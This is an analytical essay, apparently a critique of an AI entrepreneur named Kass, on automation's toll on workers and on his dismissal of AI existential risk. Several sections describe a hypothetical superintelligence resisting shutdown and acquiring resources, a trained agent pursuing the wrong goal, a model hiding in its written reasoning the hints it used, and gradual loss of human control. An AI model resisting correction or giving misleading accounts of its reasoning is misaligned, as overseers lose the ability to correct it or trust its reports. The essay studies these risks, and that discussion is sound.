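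### Lost wages come before lower prices

Kass's economic argument is about society as a whole over a long period, but a worker loses a wage all at once. Suppose a family spends $50,000 a year and automation makes everything 5% cheaper. The family saves $2,500, which does little to help if the same automation has eliminated a $60,000 salary. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their employers shrank or closed were still earning about 25% less five or six years later than they otherwise would have.

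The things such a worker needs most may not get cheaper. Televisions have become almost free, but housing, healthcare and education have not followed. If politicians are to blame, as Kass says, his promise of falling prices depends on politics as well as AI.

Money and identity are also hard to separate. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers rose by 50–100% in the year after they lost their jobs, and linked much of the longer-term rise to lower and less stable earnings. A man who can't pay his mortgage may well feel worthless, but it would be wrong to tell him that his problem is emotional when the feeling comes from the lack of money.

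Kass concedes part of this, which he calls the "distribution problem". He told McKinsey that if AI automates most work and the economy booms, "we will have to figure out how to distribute the gains", but he didn't say how. He thinks partial automation would be even trickier, because political influence would decide whose jobs survive. Dockworkers have a union and lawyers help to write the laws, whereas software engineers got rich too quickly to organise. People who lose their jobs will ask why others have kept theirs.

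Kass's worst case for the next 25 years is civil unrest "as a result of identity displacement", to which he gives roughly a 10% chance. But when he explained it to Jorgenson, he described a mostly economic grievance, in which wealth and power concentrate so quickly that people turn on the state. He also said that cheaper housing, healthcare and education would "solve all of the unrest", although they would not obviously resolve a crisis of identity.

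### Jobs in late 2026 and the apprenticeship problem

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put the American unemployment rate at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimates that data-centre projects have lifted construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. The construction jobs support Kass's point about new work, but a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

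Kass suspects that some of those layoffs have little to do with AI. In mid-2026 he said that firms such as Block, the payments company, had hired too many people during the pandemic and now had a convenient excuse. He may be right, but layoff counts also exclude people whom companies never hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

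This makes what Kass calls the apprenticeship problem more urgent. Young lawyers, consultants and analysts have traditionally learned their trade through dull tasks that AI can now do. Hotels run well, he told McKinsey, because most of their managers have done every job in the building. He expects that in twenty years people will run companies without knowing the work beneath them. His distinction between good and bad friction is hard to apply here, because a junior analyst checking spreadsheets at midnight would surely call the task vicious and might see only years later what it had taught them.

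### Can personal advice solve a social problem?

Kass ends the book with four principles: go outside, learn how to learn, be human, and lead with optimism. They match the harms fairly well. Time outdoors with friends counters isolation, learning how to learn preserves virtuous friction, and being human gives people something to value in themselves besides intelligence. He argues that optimism makes people more likely to build the future they want.

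The advice is sensible, but some people can follow it much more easily than others. Kass acknowledged this in mid-2025, when he told Info-Tech Research Group that he lives in Santa Barbara and plays beach volleyball every weekend. He added that people there enjoy much the same life regardless of how much money they have, because the beach is free. But he complained to Jorgenson that high house prices were driving the town's chefs away.

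Even people who can follow the advice may gain little by acting alone. In a book excerpt published by Thrive Global, Kass cites a study showing that people felt better after they deactivated Facebook or Instagram. His description fits an experiment reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), in which emotional state improved by only about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

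One reason may be that a person who leaves also loses contact with friends who stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that many American college students used TikTok even though they wished it didn't exist. Students wanted an average of $59 to give it up for four weeks on their own, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up.

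A student can't escape that trap just by going outside, but a school can make it easier to escape by banning phones for everyone. Kass knows this and praises the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for taking the fight over phones to school districts. He also wants towns to allow denser housing and tax second homes, which could help people who can't afford to live near their friends. He offers far less to people who have lost their salaries to automation. Learning how to learn may lead them to another job, but it doesn't give them an income in the meantime.

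## How does Kass answer the argument that AI could end humanity?

Kass does not think AI will wipe out humanity. In mid-2026 he told Young and Profiting that the argument that it will kill everyone has "no real scientific basis". He still takes seriously the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system act on the values and intentions people want it to have. But he thinks that developers are already fairly good at it, that humanity recovers from disasters, and that society will decide what machines may do. He would rather discuss concrete crimes than the odds of doom.

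### How AI could escape human control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known recent case that AI could end humanity in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with how developers make modern AI. Developers choose a training method, and a computer then adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, the way engineers design a bridge part by part. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, contrasts systems that are "grown" with systems that are "crafted". Developers often can't tell why a grown system does what it does.

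Training can therefore produce aims that nobody chose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end anyway, because it had learned to go right.

A game character that runs the wrong way harms nobody, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a machine far more capable than people. Whatever its goal, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching it off would probably help the machine achieve it. Engineers normally learn from failures and try again, but people might not survive a failure with such a machine.

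Critics can dispute every step of the argument. Training might produce aims close enough to the intended ones, or developers might learn of the danger in time from the failures of weaker models. The certainty in the book's title is much harder to defend than the claim that the risk is serious.

### Kass's answer in 2024 and in 2026

When Fast Company asked Kass about existential risk in late 2024, he divided it into harm that a machine does on its own and harm by bad actors. He worried that a machine might "unwittingly" do something terrible because its users didn't fully understand what they had asked for, and he thought it therefore had to take unintended consequences into account. He did not expect a machine to decide to kill everyone.

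This covers only part of the safety researchers' argument. People can stop an obedient machine once they notice the damage, but they may not be able to stop one that has acquired a different aim and resists correction.

When Kass spoke to McKinsey in early 2026, he no longer counted bad actors as an existential risk, and he distinguished the catastrophes he feared from "doom". In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives a reason to doubt that distinction. He argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue machine implausible.

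Kass comes close to making this mistake. He fears that individuals will produce bioweapons, and one that was deadly and contagious enough could threaten civilization even if every AI involved did exactly what its user asked. People can worry about this without disliking technology. Nielsen (2024) describes science as giving people ever more power both to improve the world and to damage it.

Kass's tone also hardened. On Young and Profiting, he said technologists were badly placed to discuss the meaning of life, "especially the AI safety folks". He added that he always jokes about not caring what people with bad personal hygiene think about humanity's future. The joke insults them without addressing their argument, and it doesn't fit everyone who has warned about the risk. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was Kass's boss, signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing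 the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

His remark about science is fairer. No experiment has shown that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, and nobody could safely run such an experiment. But experiments like the one with the coin support a premise of the argument, that training can give an AI the wrong aim without anyone noticing.

### Are developers good at alignment?

Kass told McKinsey that "we're pretty good at alignment" and that the real difficulty is the lack of a "North Star", an agreed set of values for AI to follow. People disagree about religion, culture and politics, so a model that suits one group will seem misaligned to another. He thinks this could lead AIs with different values to compete, which he called "an obvious risk". Kass gives the North Star problem its own section in the book, among the open questions.

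The disagreement is real but has little to do with extinction, since almost everyone, whatever their religion or politics, wants humanity to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could reliably give a superintelligent machine even that value, and if developers can't, agreeing on a North Star won't help.

The best test of Kass's claim came several months after he made it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling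 out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Kass can fairly say that current models have not caused a catastrophe, but METR's reasoning gives much less support to the claim that developers have mastered alignment. If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it will rise as models improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too.

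### Systems that work for the wrong reasons

Kass himself explains why good behaviour is weak evidence. He told McKinsey that one of the dystopias he often talks about is a world "where everything works, but we don't know why". People might one day find that it had been working for the wrong reasons. He compared this to *Soylent Green*, a film in which people live on a manufactured food without knowing what is in it.

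The AI in the coin experiment was such a system, and it looked well aligned until the researchers moved the coin. Kass's fear therefore undermines his confidence, because people who don't know why a model behaves well can't be sure it will keep doing so in a new situation.

Kass's remedy is explainability, meaning that people can find out how a model reached its decision. In late 2024 he told Fast Company that it would be "inherently dangerous" to expect a perfect explanation, since much of what happens inside a model can't be explained. He proposed standards only for tasks that require an explanation, such as writing an insurance policy. By early 2026 he was asking for more, saying that models should be "very transparent".

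The earlier proposal would help someone challenge an insurer, but it wouldn't reveal a dangerous aim that affects a model's behaviour across many tasks. Models can also give misleading explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it had used the hint to reach its answer. A regulator who relied on that reasoning would usually have missed what had changed the answer. To help much against misalignment, an explainability standard would need to test explanations against the model's behaviour.

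### Is p(doom) too abstract?

Kass told McKinsey that talk of p(doom) makes the danger of AI misuse "too abstract", so he would rather ask about theft. He gave no p(doom) of his own in seven interviews between late 2024 and mid-2026.

Kass does give rough odds for other things. For example, he told Jorgenson there was a 10% chance of civil unrest, the worst of his three possible paths to 2050. None of the three involved machines escaping human control, and he considered war between countries unlikely.

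The public has not found p(doom) too abstract. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September, when a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely. Millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Axios called p(doom) a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people.

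A better objection is that nobody knows how to calculate the probability that AI will end humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but AI has caused no extinctions to count. Someone who puts the probability at 10% may just be expressing a strong feeling.

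Still, a vague probability can matter when the stakes are this high. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million deaths on average, and a 0.1% chance equals eight million. Talking about theft may well lead to better laws against it, but it doesn't change the chance of extinction.

### Does past survival show that humanity is safe?

In early 2025, Kass told Info-Tech Research Group that he shouldn't have to prove that the world will get better. He said "I actually think the onus is on someone else" to show that civilization has peaked. He called humans "exceptionally resilient" and said very few disasters would make him accept a pessimist's "I told you so", apparently because recovery might just take longer than a lifetime. A few months later, he told Digital Disruption that even a nuclear war would not end the species. He said it would set humanity "way back", and people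 would resolve never to fight another.

Extinction is the one disaster that leaves nobody to recover from it or record it. If 100 civilizations each faced a 10% chance of extinction every century, about 35 would remain after ten centuries, and people in all 35 could truthfully say that their civilization had survived every crisis so far.

*An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, uses humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. It concludes that the risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year. The estimate excludes dangers that people create, because humanity has no long record of surviving a new technology. Neanderthals had survived for hundreds of thousands of years but died out after modern humans arrived.

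Kass partly accepted this when he agreed with Nielson that a mistake with technology might one day outpace any correction. That concession makes it harder to put the whole burden of proof on pessimists. Drug companies must show that a medicine is reasonably safe before selling it, even though medicine has improved enormously over the past century. A person can also expect the world to keep improving and still oppose building superintelligence.

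### Can society refuse?

Kass's most distinctive answer is that societal thresholds will restrain AI. He often points to nuclear power. Countries learned to build reactors in the 1950s, built many, and then, as he told Jorgenson, decided they didn't want more. On Digital Disruption, he said moral objections had similarly held back gene editing.

Both examples show that public opposition can slow a technology but may not stop every use of it. Opposition to nuclear power did not get rid of nuclear weapons, and nine countries still have about 12,000 warheads between them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against it. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

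People also don't necessarily refuse the most dangerous technologies. Kass regrets that countries rejected nuclear power, and blames that decision for the lack of abundant energy today. He makes a similar complaint about self-driving cars. He thinks they would save many lives, but told the podcast *Young and Profiting* that only 35% of people were excited about them. In *Illegal Automation*, a paper he described on the podcast, he counted 1.5 million American jobs that are illegal to automate. By his own account, those laws protect workers with political influence, so they aren't much of a defence against a dangerous model.

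Kass's favourite story about lifts illustrates another problem. He says that in 1855 people were afraid to ride in Elisha Otis's new safety lift, so the company added a mirror, music and an operator. (Otis installed his first commercial passenger lift two years later, and recorded music came long after that.) As Kass points out, people started riding in the lift even though none of these changes made it safer. The reassurance did no harm because Otis's lift already worked, but a company could reassure people about an unsafe AI model in much the same way, perhaps by giving it a friendly voice.

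The larger weakness is that societal thresholds mostly govern how people use a technology after someone has built it. Kass told Digital Disruption that "we can't really stop the progress." But a superintelligent machine might be dangerous while its developers were still training or testing it, before the public could refuse it.

Society may have the least control over scientific research, where Kass expects AI to do the most good. He told Young and Profiting that even policymakers couldn't stop a cure for cancer, and told Jorgenson that a company could bring a drug to market in six months. A small laboratory wouldn't need the public's permission to study viruses with AI.

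Competition makes restraint harder still, because a developer that waits may lose to one that doesn't. In early 2025 Kass told Info-Tech Research Group that talk of an AI arms race with China was inappropriate. He said it served Palantir, a defence contractor whose technology chief had claimed there was one, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek showed AI research had become a commodity everyone could share. Palantir does have an interest in such talk, but shared research could just as easily speed up the race, because a company whose rivals can quickly copy its advances has to keep making new ones to stay ahead.

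### Losing control without a revolt

People could also lose control of their future without any machine rebelling, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled most of those roles better and more cheaply, organisations that kept relying on people would fall behind, and those that switched to machines would have less reason to care what people wanted. Each step might seem sensible to whoever took it, but people could end up unable to regain their influence. Such a permanent loss would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

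This casts doubt on the most optimistic of Kass's three paths. He told Jorgenson that the economist Nouriel Roubini had forecast 80% unemployment in 2060, with the economy growing 20% a year. Kass hopes that people will then find meaning in being parents or painters. But people whose work nobody needs can't strike for a share of the wealth, and they may have little other power to get one.

Kass sees part of the danger. In May 2026, he said his greatest fear was that people will "sleepwalk into a future we didn't choose", which comes close to describing it. On Young and Profiting, he imagined one company making everyone's purchases. He had watched about 20 people shop at an expensive grocery store in Santa Barbara and asked why they chose the brands they did. About 80% said the product was their favourite, but they had tried only that one. He concluded that most people would gladly let a machine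 choose for them, and called the result an "insidious dystopia" because it would feel so much like ordinary life.

Kass proposes an open internet to which people bring their own AI agents, each acting only for its owner. This could stop a single company from controlling everyone's choices. However, it depends on agents reliably doing what their owners want, which is the alignment problem again. It also wouldn't stop employers from replacing workers with cheaper machines.

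### Standards and regulation

In late 2024, Kass told Fast Company, "I fully support the regulation of AI." He proposed international standards for measuring all models, with penalties for companies that use models that fall short. The developers of those models would not necessarily be penalized. This fits his later opposition to holding developers liable, but the proposal would do little about a model that causes harm before anyone buys it.

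His North Star problem also makes the proposal harder to carry out, because countries can't easily set a standard for alignment if, as he says, they don't agree on what alignment looks like. They could start with a few requirements that most would probably accept, such as that a model must not deceive the people supervising it or resist shutdown. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that even these requirements would be hard to test.

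Kass has been much less enthusiastic about actual laws. He said that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, hadn't changed anyone's behaviour. Asked about a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed, he warned against celebrating "policy for the sake of policy" but didn't say which parts he would change. He argued that bad policy can have consequences "that you cannot unwind". That is a good reason to regulate carefully, but legislators can repeal a law, whereas extinction would be permanent.

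Kass exaggerated when he later complained that Europe's liability rules would keep people from building open models. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some of its requirements, and its new product-liability directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. He preferred China's approach, which he described as letting companies build freely while the state guides how people use the results. This again leaves the building of dangerous models largely unregulated.

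### A stronger case for worrying about misuse first

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more careful defence of priorities like Kass's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI could matter as much as electricity, but expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the major risks. They argue that a system that badly misread its instructions would probably fail at smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. People can also limit a system's access and monitor what it does.

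They are more worried about misuse, and they don't expect developers to prevent it just by training models to refuse. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. An email provider that sees the same message going to thousands of strangers has a better chance of catching the fraud. Their broader goal is resilience, preparing society to limit the damage and recover whichever forecast about AI turns out to be right. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power, a concern Kass shares.

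This argument is stronger than pointing to humanity's past survival, because it explains how people would keep control. It can still be challenged, because companies are giving AI agents more access and responsibility, and a capable model might behave well on small tasks but not on large ones. Models have also improved a great deal since Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay, although both writers already expected AI's abilities to advance faster than its use.

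Kass agrees with them that society will adopt AI slowly, but disagrees about how powerful it will become. They doubt that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a coherent idea. In early 2025 Kass spoke to Info-Tech Research Group of a world where AI is intellectually equal to humans "or far superior". A year later he told Jorgenson that AI would very likely help find a cure for some major disease within five years. The more powerful he expects AI to be, the less he can rely on their reasons for treating misalignment as a secondary risk.
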